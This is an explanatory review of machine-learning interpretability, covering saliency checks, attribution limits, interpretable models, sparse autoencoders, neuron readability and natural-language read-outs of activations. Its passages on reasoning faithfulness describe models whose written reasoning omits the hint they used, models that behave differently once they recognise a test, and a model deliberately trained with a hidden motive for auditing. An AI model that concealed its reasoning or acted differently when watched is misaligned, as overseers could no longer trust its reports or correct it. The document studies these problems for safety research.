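Anyone with access to the model can verify a counterfactual by entering the new values, so its faithfulness is much easier to establish than an attribution's. But a counterfactual covers very little. Suppose the two-factor model raises an alarm at a risk of 0.50. For a patient with both factors, "no alarm without A" and "no alarm without B" are both true. A doctor who sees only the first may conclude that B is harmless. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving several different counterfactuals and considering which circumstances a person can change. Rudin replies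 that the smallest change may differ from person to person, and that a counterfactual doesn't help anyone combine the model's output with facts outside its database.

With images, the smallest change that switches a network's output from "dog" to "cat" is usually an adversarial alteration that nobody can see, so an explanation based on it would be two pictures that look identical. Researchers can avoid this by allowing only realistic changes, for example by morphing one face into another until the output changes.

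### Destroying the model to test the explanation

Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody has a known correct explanation to compare against. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test that doesn't need one. If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, the map should change when researchers destroy that learning.

In their first check, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. It could learn the shuffled labels only by memorising them, and it reached over 95% accuracy on them but did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

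Plain gradient maps changed under both checks, as did those from GradCAM, a method that uses the gradient at a late layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward calculation, failed. In the first check, its maps did not change however much of the network the researchers randomised. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects in a picture and needs no training. Such a map can look convincing because a person would also look at the outline of the bird.

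Once the network's top layers were randomized, Integrated Gradients produced a pattern of pixels counting for and against the class that was unrelated to the original one. The bird was still visible in the map, though, because the method multiplies each gradient by a quantity that depends on the pixel's own value. An analyst judging by eye could therefore have mistaken the map for an explanation of a working network.

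*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the outcome of the original check depends on the images. When a picture contains only one object, a map has little else to highlight, whether or not the network is trained. The paper used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation then highlighted that object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. Failing the original check is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed.

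Passing the check in which the weights become random layer by layer is also weak evidence that a method reports what the model uses. Two newer methods pass it, the one in *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and the interpretable image network in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Their maps must therefore depend on the weights, but a map could depend on every weight and still rank the regions wrongly.

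### When methods disagree

Practitioners often run several explanation methods and hope that they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. When comparing explanations, they mostly looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

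The researchers then applied six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, to models trained on four datasets. One model was a neural network that used seven inputs to predict whether COMPAS, the court risk score, would rate a defendant as high or low risk. Even with so few inputs, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for several defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other.

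On news articles, most pairs of explanation methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods ranked patches or single pixels. LIME and SHAP ranked patches similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad ranked pixels with almost no correlation (0.001). SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image.

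Some of this disagreement is harmless. Suppose a simple model calculates a 60-year-old smoker's risk score as 0.01 × age + 0.3 × smoking. The gradient method ranks smoking first, because 0.3 is greater than 0.01. Multiplying each gradient by its input ranks age first, because age contributes 0.6 to the score and smoking 0.3. Both rankings are correct, because the first compares the effects of a one-unit change and the second compares how much each term adds to the score. Krishna and colleagues found that these two methods consistently disagreed on the court data, while methods with similar definitions agreed.

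Unfortunately, both results reach the user as a list of "important features". Krishna and colleagues showed people with experience of machine learning conflicting explanations of the same prediction and asked how they would choose between them. Of the responses, 86% amounted to either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing.

### What attributions cannot tell

People often want to know how a model's output would change if a feature changed. A loan applicant asks whether a higher credit score would help, and an engineer asks whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot in general answer such questions better than a random guess.

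The theorem covers every attribution method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output over a set of baseline cases. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the same share it would get if its function were the whole model.

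Two further assumptions concern the setting. First, the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes some values outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models includes models that behave near the case in any way the user wants to distinguish and follow simple bent lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

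Now let a user apply any rule that decides between two kinds of behaviour, such as "rising" and "falling", from the attribution alone. Sensitivity is the rule's lowest chance of detecting a falling model, and specificity is its lowest chance of correctly passing a rising one. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 on each, so no rule beats it.

Suppose a model estimates risk from blood pressure alone, and gives a patient 0.50 when its average for all patients is 0.30. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference, 0.20. The attribution is the same whether the model's estimate is rising or falling with blood pressure at the patient's value. The proof extends this to many features. For any behaviour near the case and any attribution, it constructs a model that has both by adjusting the output far from the case.

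This result concerns the worst model in a large class, and training does not pick models at random from that class. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. In one very simple family of curves, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and compared the effect with what the attributions implied. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets. On the three image datasets, every method did about as well as guessing, but the features there were single pixels, which few users would ask about.

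Despite the theorem, all the usual methods work if the model is linear, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Most importantly, a user can test a feature directly by changing it and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to find out whether ten pixels of a watermark affect the output, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided that the output cannot change too abruptly. A computer can easily do this many runs, but the number grows exponentially with the number of features that the user varies together, and the user must already suspect the watermark.

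*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining, and complete in the sense of ordering every pair of features. The proof assumes only the Rashomon effect, which is that equally good models can use different patterns. Suppose food and fuel prices are strongly correlated, and one good model relies on food prices while another relies on fuel prices. A faithful ranking has to change when retraining replaces the first model with the second, and a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the models. The remaining option is to leave the two prices unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete.

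### Tests with a known answer

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the measures of faithfulness that researchers use. One is how far the output falls when the highest-scoring features are removed. Another is how much of the output remains when only those features are kept. A third is whether the shares add up. SHAP passes this third test by construction, but in the two-factor example it gives A a share of 0.40, while removing A lowers the risk by 0.60.

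Much of the recent work therefore uses artificial tasks in which the correct explanation is known in advance. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) warns against scoring explanations by what truly causes the outcome, because if a model relies on a shortcut, a faithful explanation has to show that shortcut. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The background is unrelated to the label, so a map that highlights it is almost certainly wrong. This would be less certain with photographs of birds, since a network may well use the branch or the sky.

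*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) applies the same idea to text. It uses data in which neither the words nor their positions should carry any information about the class, so a consistent preference for, say, the first word must come from the explanation method. These designs make errors easy to detect, but a method that does well on simple artificial data may still do badly on real data such as X-rays.

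*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested explanations by intervening in a real language model. It compared attributions for 116 features inside the model with the effects of changing those features directly. SHAP's ranking of the features by importance correlated weakly with the measured effects, at 0.26 to 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation was indistinguishable from zero for whether a feature pushed the output up or down. Data scientists told Krishna and colleagues that they rely on this direction. In the simpler of the two set-ups, the weights of a linear formula did better on direction, at 0.41.

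Newer methods pass the easiest test, which is whether their explanations depend on the model at all. But given the results of stricter tests from 2026, analysts have little reason to treat an attribution as more than a hint about what to test next.

### Using a model that needs no explanation

Rudin argues that developers should avoid this problem in high-stakes decisions by using inherently interpretable models, whose explanation is the calculation itself. The standard example comes from a mid-1990s project that *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, recounts and extends. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

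A third system, which learned readable rules, produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The rule described a real pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide on admission could have sent asthmatic patients home, even though their lower risk depended on that care.

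The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew ways to correct the networks for asthma, but they could not tell what else needed correcting. Perhaps pregnant patients also received prompt care and therefore looked safe. So the team chose logistic regression, in which they could simply change the weight for asthma.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients and 46 features, with a more flexible kind of interpretable model:

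risk score = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Each f is a curve learned from the data, and its graph shows how the score varies with, for example, age. A few terms take two features at once and appear as coloured grids, which could show the joint effect that the Shapley shares hid in the two-factor example. The pneumonia model has 56 terms. Its graph for asthma again showed a lower risk, and an expert could delete or redraw that graph.

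The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed a lower risk, probably for the same reason. The summary of a later conference talk, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports that the rule-learning system of the 1990s had missed the patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Switching the asthma entry on and off would also have exposed the asthma problem in a neural network, but only if somebody had thought to test asthma. The graphs show every term, including those nobody suspected, which is the best argument for using an interpretable model instead of questioning an opaque one. People still needed medical knowledge to recognise that a term was dangerous, and knowledge of hospital practice to explain it.

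Interpretability did not reduce the model's accuracy. Caruana and colleagues used AUC to compare several methods at predicting pneumonia deaths and at a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Form | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Interpretable | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Curves and pairs | Interpretable | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
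| Random forest (many decision trees) | Opaque | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | Opaque | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

However, the readmission data have thousands of attributes. A person can look up any one graph in a model that large but can hardly keep the whole model in mind.

Rudin believes that this result is typical of data in tables with meaningful columns. In her work on predicting failures of New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved accuracy by more than that. On court data from Florida, the three-rule CORELS model is about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 items of information. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of the items, most COMPAS forms contain an error.

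Interpretable models cost more effort to build. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, although CORELS solved the problem for the Florida data in under a minute. Experts also have to decide what counts as interpretable in their field.

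### The price on images and text

The usual reply is that simple models are less accurate on raw images or text. Lundberg and Lee developed SHAP because complex models are often the most accurate on large modern datasets. A pixel has no meaning of its own, so a short list of rules about pixels is useless. A formula with one weight per word is easy to read, but it gives "the drug failed, not the patient" the same score as "the patient failed, not the drug".

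Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but denies that the networks have to be opaque. Her example is a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images. It may find that the head resembles one typical sparrow's head and the throat another's, and it adds up these similarities to reach its answer. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were derived from.

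The comparison with typical parts is a step in the network's calculation, so the explanation is faithful about that step. But the many opaque layers before it determine what counts as similar. A person can see that the network matched two heads without knowing whether it used the beak, the colour or one of the invisible cues that adversarial examples exploit.

The loss in accuracy therefore depends on how much of the calculation a person must be able to follow. Rudin's figures suggest that it is small if only the last step must be readable, but it can be large if every quantity must have a name. The retinal photographs give a rough idea of the loss on one task. Given one man and one woman, the formula based on eye doctors' own measurements would rank them wrongly about 22 times in 100, compared with about 3 times for the neural network.

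Rudin has proposed that any organisation introducing an opaque model for high-stakes decisions should have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This would give a hospital or court better figures on how much accuracy it would lose by choosing an interpretable model. She also suggests a stricter rule that would forbid an opaque model wherever an interpretable one performs equally well.

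## Can what a language model has detected be read out in plain language?

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Unlike a bird classifier, it can write sentences about its own output. Analysts increasingly give such models piles of documents and ask what stands out. Suppose a model processes 400 messages from local contacts and rates a district's risk of unrest as high. If the analyst asks for its reasons, it will give fluent ones. Researchers with access to the network can also try to translate its activations into words. In both cases, the text may sound plausible without accurately describing what the model used.

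### The reasons a model writes down

Current models usually write out some reasoning before they answer. Researchers plant a hint to test whether this reasoning reflects what led to the answer.

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. They keep the cases in which the answer switches to C, since the hint probably caused the switch.
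4. They count how often the written reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

If 80 out of 200 answers switch, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 20 of those 80 cases, the score is 25%. Some answers would have changed anyway if the question were simply asked again, so careful versions of the test correct for chance.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found average scores of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. They also trained a model on questions where the hint pointed to a wrong answer, and rewarded it for choosing that answer. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six set-ups its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In those five, an analyst who relied on the written reasoning would almost always have missed that the model was using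 the hint as a shortcut.

The test can only detect when a model omits an influence that researchers planted. A model whose reasoning mentions every hint may still omit other influences on its answer.

The case for trusting written reasoning is stronger on hard problems, because the network computes each new token from the text so far, including what it has written itself. If it cannot do a long multiplication in one pass, the intermediate results it writes down become inputs to the answer. But newer models seem to depend less on writing out their steps. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites a report by OpenAI that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These 2026 findings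 give analysts less reason to rely on what a model writes, though they do not come from hint tests.

### Splitting activations into features

The alternative is to look inside the network. Researchers first tried to label its individual units, called neurons, but many neurons responded to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

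The usual explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neuron values. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the text it processes is about grain prices, football or weddings. The network could represent the three topics as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), three arrows 120 degrees apart. If only one topic comes up at a time, the pair of numbers identifies it. But the first neuron's value changes with all three topics, so no single label fits it.

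A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, much smaller network that tries to undo this mixing. Goodfire's *Understanding and steering Llama 3* describes it as a two-layer network with a penalty that favours sparsity, meaning that most of the numbers in its middle layer are zero. In a common version, it converts an activation x into a longer list of numbers f, called features, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

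f = max(0, Ax + a)

x̂ = Bf + b

Training adjusts A, B, a and b to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term penalises a poor rebuild, and the second penalises using many features at once. In the example, A could hold the three arrows as its rows. An activation of (1, 0) then gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing negative numbers with zero leaves only the feature for grain prices. (A "feature" here is a pattern in the network's activations, not a part of the input.)

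In 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

The autoencoder produces numbered features without names. To label a feature, researchers collect the passages where it is most active and ask a person or another language model what those passages have in common. They can then test the label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text.

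*NeuronScope* (2026) argues that forcing a single description on each neuron or feature produces vague labels that miss the specific patterns it responds to. A label based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly may also be wrong about the weaker ones. Such a label also describes what activates the feature, which may differ from how the feature affects the model's output.

Even good labels can be too numerous to use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that an autoencoder works on one token at a time, so even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. The researchers call many of these "boring" because they concern syntax or the choice of a particular token. The researchers therefore tried averaging the model's activations over a whole turn of a conversation before splitting them into features. In one example, a model wrongly gave 95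 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

Averaging the features loses some of the detail that distinguishes one turn from another. A language model acting as judge picked the right turn from ten candidates 95% of the time using the ordinary features, but only 74% of the time using the averaged ones. However, it preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn in 77% of comparisons. An analyst would need the ordinary features to find out which phrase set off a warning, but would do better with the averaged ones to get the gist.

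### Do single neurons already have one meaning?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that neurons are mostly readable, which would let researchers do without the autoencoder. Each neuron has two "poles", one for positive activation and one for negative. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

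Cammarata believes that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence. He retrained an old image network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Other neurons look incoherent only because researchers see just the end of a gradual process. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it mixed unrelated things.

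He calls the 90% figure preliminary and warns that it depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how many weak activations are included. The definition matters because a broad enough label can make almost any collection look like one thing.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report firmer measurements from a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons and gave these to another model, which predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. But the comparison passages were random text, so the predictor did not have to tell a neuron's topic from closely related ones. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with values predicted from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. They accept that some neurons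 have several unrelated roles.

Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) is about what a neuron adds to the model's output. In one example, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active in two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both, it pushes the model towards the token "John", but an automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name. Across the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

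This result is compatible with the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. It differs from Cammarata's claim because he counts a neuron's functions across all its uses, while Shone and Dunlap count what it contributes on one occasion.

Even if individual neurons were readable, their number would still be a problem. Tigges and colleagues found that their model's predictions worsened only slightly when they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each token. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had also reported that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by a research group posting as inneratom-ai (2026), points out that Tigges and colleagues had left one always-active part of the network untouched. When the group counted that part too, the share of neurons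 kept rose from about 8% to about 18%.

The group then applied the same limit on lost accuracy to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, where a 400-token message would involve over 100 million neuron activations. Far fewer may matter for any one answer, but somebody has to find them, and a plain label on each would not by itself explain the model's rating of a district. The group has not yet tested the 90% claim.

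A handful of neurons can be enough for some tasks, such as detecting harmful text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) selected neurons for this task by what activates them and what they contribute. These neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An analyst who already has labelled examples would therefore do better to train a classifier.

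### Turning an activation into a paragraph

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) introduced a method that produces whole sentences instead of lists of labelled parts. The method uses three copies of a language model, each with a different role.

- The *target* is the model under study. Its weights stay fixed, and it supplies the activations.
- The *verbalizer* takes one activation from the target and writes a short text.
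- The *reconstructor* sees only that text and produces a list of numbers, which should match the original activation.

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, and both are adjusted to improve the match. Researchers measure the match by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h is an original activation, ĥ its reconstruction and h̄ the average of all the activations. A perfect rebuild scores 1, and giving the average every time scores 0. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentator's account of the method, trained systems reach 0.6 to 0.8. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports about 0.7 for a version trained on the open model Qwen.

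A text can produce a good reconstruction and still contain false sentences. The score depends on the text t only through the reconstruction R(t), so a true text and a false one get the same score if they lead to the same numbers. Suppose the target is processing a message about a protest at a grain market, and the verbalizer produces: "A protest at a bakery over bread prices. The writer is afraid." If bakeries and grain markets produce similar activations, "bakery" barely lowers the score. If the reconstructor makes no use of remarks about the writer, the second sentence doesn't lower it at all. Deleting a sentence and measuring the match again would show whether the reconstructor uses it, but a false sentence can also improve the match. And with an FVE of 0.7, 30% of the variance remains unexplained, which could include what an analyst wants to know.

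The score also does not require readable English, so the two networks could in principle settle on a private code. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that their training does not explicitly reward text for being interpretable or faithful. The readable style comes largely from an earlier stage of training, in which the networks learn from summaries written by another Claude model. That model was instructed to imagine the internal processing of a language model reading the passage, so the networks' text would sound like an account of a model's thinking even where it was wrong.

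Anthropic admits that the texts sometimes contain invented details. For example, one text described the input as including the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not there. A reader can catch such an error by looking at the input, but has no similar way to check a claim about the model's internal reasoning. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. *Natural Language Autoencoders* also describes the method as computationally intensive, because the verbalizer generates hundreds of tokens for every activation.

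### What the read-outs have found

In the most informative test, the answer was known because researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive. This motive led to dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. Automated auditors then investigated the model and had to name the single motive behind the habits, without access to the training data that had implanted it. They succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools.

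The method made success at least four times as likely, which is good evidence that the texts contain useful information. But the auditors still failed in at least 85% of attempts, even though the model was built to have a motive for them to find. A real model may have none, and an auditor who expects to find one could read it into the texts.

The method's texts also helped researchers find the training data that made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answer English questions in other languages. This is a good use of an unreliable read-out because the researchers could examine the data themselves once they knew where to look.

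Anthropic has also used the texts to look for signs that a model treats a situation as a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Such signs appeared 16% of the time in a test of destructive actions during coding, on 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations, so the verbalizer does not produce such remarks about everything. But artificial tests often look artificial, so a verbalizer that only worked out what the input was and commented on it might produce the same contrast.

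### Do read-outs add anything to the input?

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested that possibility on two earlier methods. They call information *privileged* if it can be obtained from a model's internal state but not from its inputs and outputs. Both methods insert activations from a target model into a second language model, the verbalizer, and ask it a question. Patchscopes inserts the activation for one token and needs no extra training when the two models are the same. LIT first trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations, then inserts the activations for all the tokens.

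A common benchmark asks for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For comparison, Li and colleagues gave the verbalizer the original text and the question, without activations.

| Method | What the verbalizer receives | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 | Accuracy, Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | One token's activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LIT | All tokens' activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
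| Comparison | Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The activations gave no overall advantage, so a high score on this benchmark is not evidence that a method reads anything beyond the input.

They next trained a separate model to recover the input text from the activations and answered the questions from the recovered text. This did about as well as LIT for most of the categories. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by reconstructing the input and answering from its own general knowledge.

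To separate what the target knew from what the verbalizer knew, Li and colleagues invented people with a country, a favourite food and other attributes, and trained only the target on their biographies. In one version, the attributes fitted stereotypes associated with the names. LIT named the right country 72% of the time in this version, but 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. After the shuffle, the verbalizer's answers agreed better with the original stereotypes than with what the target had learned. In a third version, the researchers made up both the people and the attributes, and both methods scored zero on every question, although the target had learned the facts.

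The researchers also reversed the arrangement, so that only the verbalizer had learned the made-up facts. A faithful read-out should then have scored zero. Accuracy instead ranged from 12% to 50%, depending on the method and attribute, because the verbalizer was supplying facts that the target did not have.

The experiments mostly used question-answering tasks and models with about 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. They did not cover natural language autoencoders, which are trained differently and whose results in the hidden-motive test are harder to attribute to the input alone. Still, training for reconstruction also rewards a verbalizer for describing the input, because the activation contains so much information about it. *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* compared natural language autoencoders with two other ways of verbalizing a model's state and found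 that the methods fail in different ways. On questions about test awareness, the autoencoder's text sometimes contained nothing that helped answer the question, while a method for querying the activations directly could produce an answer based on the wrong source.

An analyst could borrow the text-only comparison. If a read-out suggests that a district's high rating came from messages about grain prices, the analyst can give the same messages to another language model and ask it to guess the reason for the rating. If the guess matches the read-out, the read-out may still be right, but it provides little evidence about how the first model reached its rating. The analyst can then remove the messages about grain prices and run the first model again.

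### The laboratories change their aims

The largest interpretability teams have changed their goals because networks are hard to read reliably. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced a turn to "pragmatic" interpretability in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team, which had aimed to work out a network's whole mechanism, now chooses problems in AI safety and measures its progress by tasks with a clear result.

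Sparse autoencoders were one reason for the change. The team spent much of 2024 on them and improved measures such as how accurately they reconstruct a model's activations, but could not tell what a better score meant for understanding the model. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations that researchers had not expected. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, simpler tools work better, such as a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation.

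Nanda's favourite example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misbehaviour, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations for prompts about being in a test and for prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted that difference from its activations while it ran. The model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The researchers did not need to understand the rest of the network to do this.

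One reader of DeepMind's announcement objected that this approach may steer people away from important discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. The team accepts that more ambitious work might succeed with time and does not argue for stopping it.

Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that the team had focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, and that it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One of his reasons is that written reasoning is becoming less useful, which makes methods that inspect activations more urgent. He reports that translating activations into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary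 line of defence.

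## Have people ever learned a pattern that a machine found first?

Even an unreliable read-out can suggest something worth testing, as the retina networks gave eye specialists something to look for. In two other studies, one about judges in North Carolina and the other about chess, researchers went further. They took a pattern from a trained model, taught it to people and measured how much they learned.

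### Faces and jail

Within a day or two of an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. By law, the decision should depend on the defendant's risk of flight or rearrest. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), Ludwig and Mullainathan used records of 51,751 arrests in one county to build and test models of the judges' decisions.

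They trained one model on the charge, criminal record, age and gender, and a neural network on nothing but the pixels of the mug shot. Together the two had an AUC of 0.780, while the network alone had 0.625. Since guessing gives 0.5, the face accounts for

(0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) ≈ 45%

of the predictive performance. On another measure, R², which is the share of all the variation in decisions that a model accounts for, the two together scored 0.11 and the network alone 0.03, so the face's part is about 27%. The face therefore explains between a quarter and nearly half of the *predictable* variation. Most of the variation was not predictable at all, and the face accounts for only about 3% of the total.

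The pattern still made a large difference to some defendants. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest face-based predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The gap in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was 4.8 points.

The network predicts judges' decisions rather than defendants' behavior, so Ludwig and Mullainathan also asked whether judges might be using the face as a sign of real risk. Among released defendants, the face-based prediction was related to rearrest, but only about half as strongly as needed to justify the weight judges seem to give it. They tentatively conclude that the judges are making an error. The evidence is indirect, because police may also react to faces when choosing whom to arrest, and nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

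Age, gender, race, skin tone, four traits that psychologists already study (such as looking trustworthy) and ordinary people's guesses together explained 22% of the variation in the network's predictions. But the network remained almost as useful for predicting judges' decisions after the researchers accounted for all of these, so it had also learned something that nobody had named.

### Making the difference visible

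Saliency maps did not help name the pattern. When the researchers tried one on a network that estimated age, it highlighted almost the whole face, because age affects nearly every part of a face.

Ludwig and Mullainathan altered the faces instead. Changing the pixels directly to raise the prediction soon produces something that does not look like a face. So they trained two networks, one to make synthetic mug shots and the other to tell them from real ones, until the first made realistic faces. That network turns a list of numbers into a face, and a small change to the list gives a slightly different face that is still realistic. Starting from a random face, they changed its list in many small steps to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail. One resulting pair of pictures shows what looks like the same man, with a predicted chance of 13% in one and 41% in the other.

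They first tried this "morphing" on age. People who did not know what the pairs had in common picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

For the jail predictions, 54 online workers saw 50 morphed pairs each. They guessed which face had the higher predicted chance of jail, saw the right answer after each guess and earned a bonus when they were correct. At first they did little better than chance, but after 30 pairs they were right 67% of the time. The researchers then asked them to describe the difference, and nearly 40% said it was how *well-groomed* the person looked.

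To find a second feature, the researchers trained a new network on pairs of defendants, one jailed and one released, who were matched for grooming and skin tone so that the network could not rely on either. They showed new morphs made with this network to 52 other people. About 22% of the comments described a wider or fuller face, which the researchers called *heavy-faced*.

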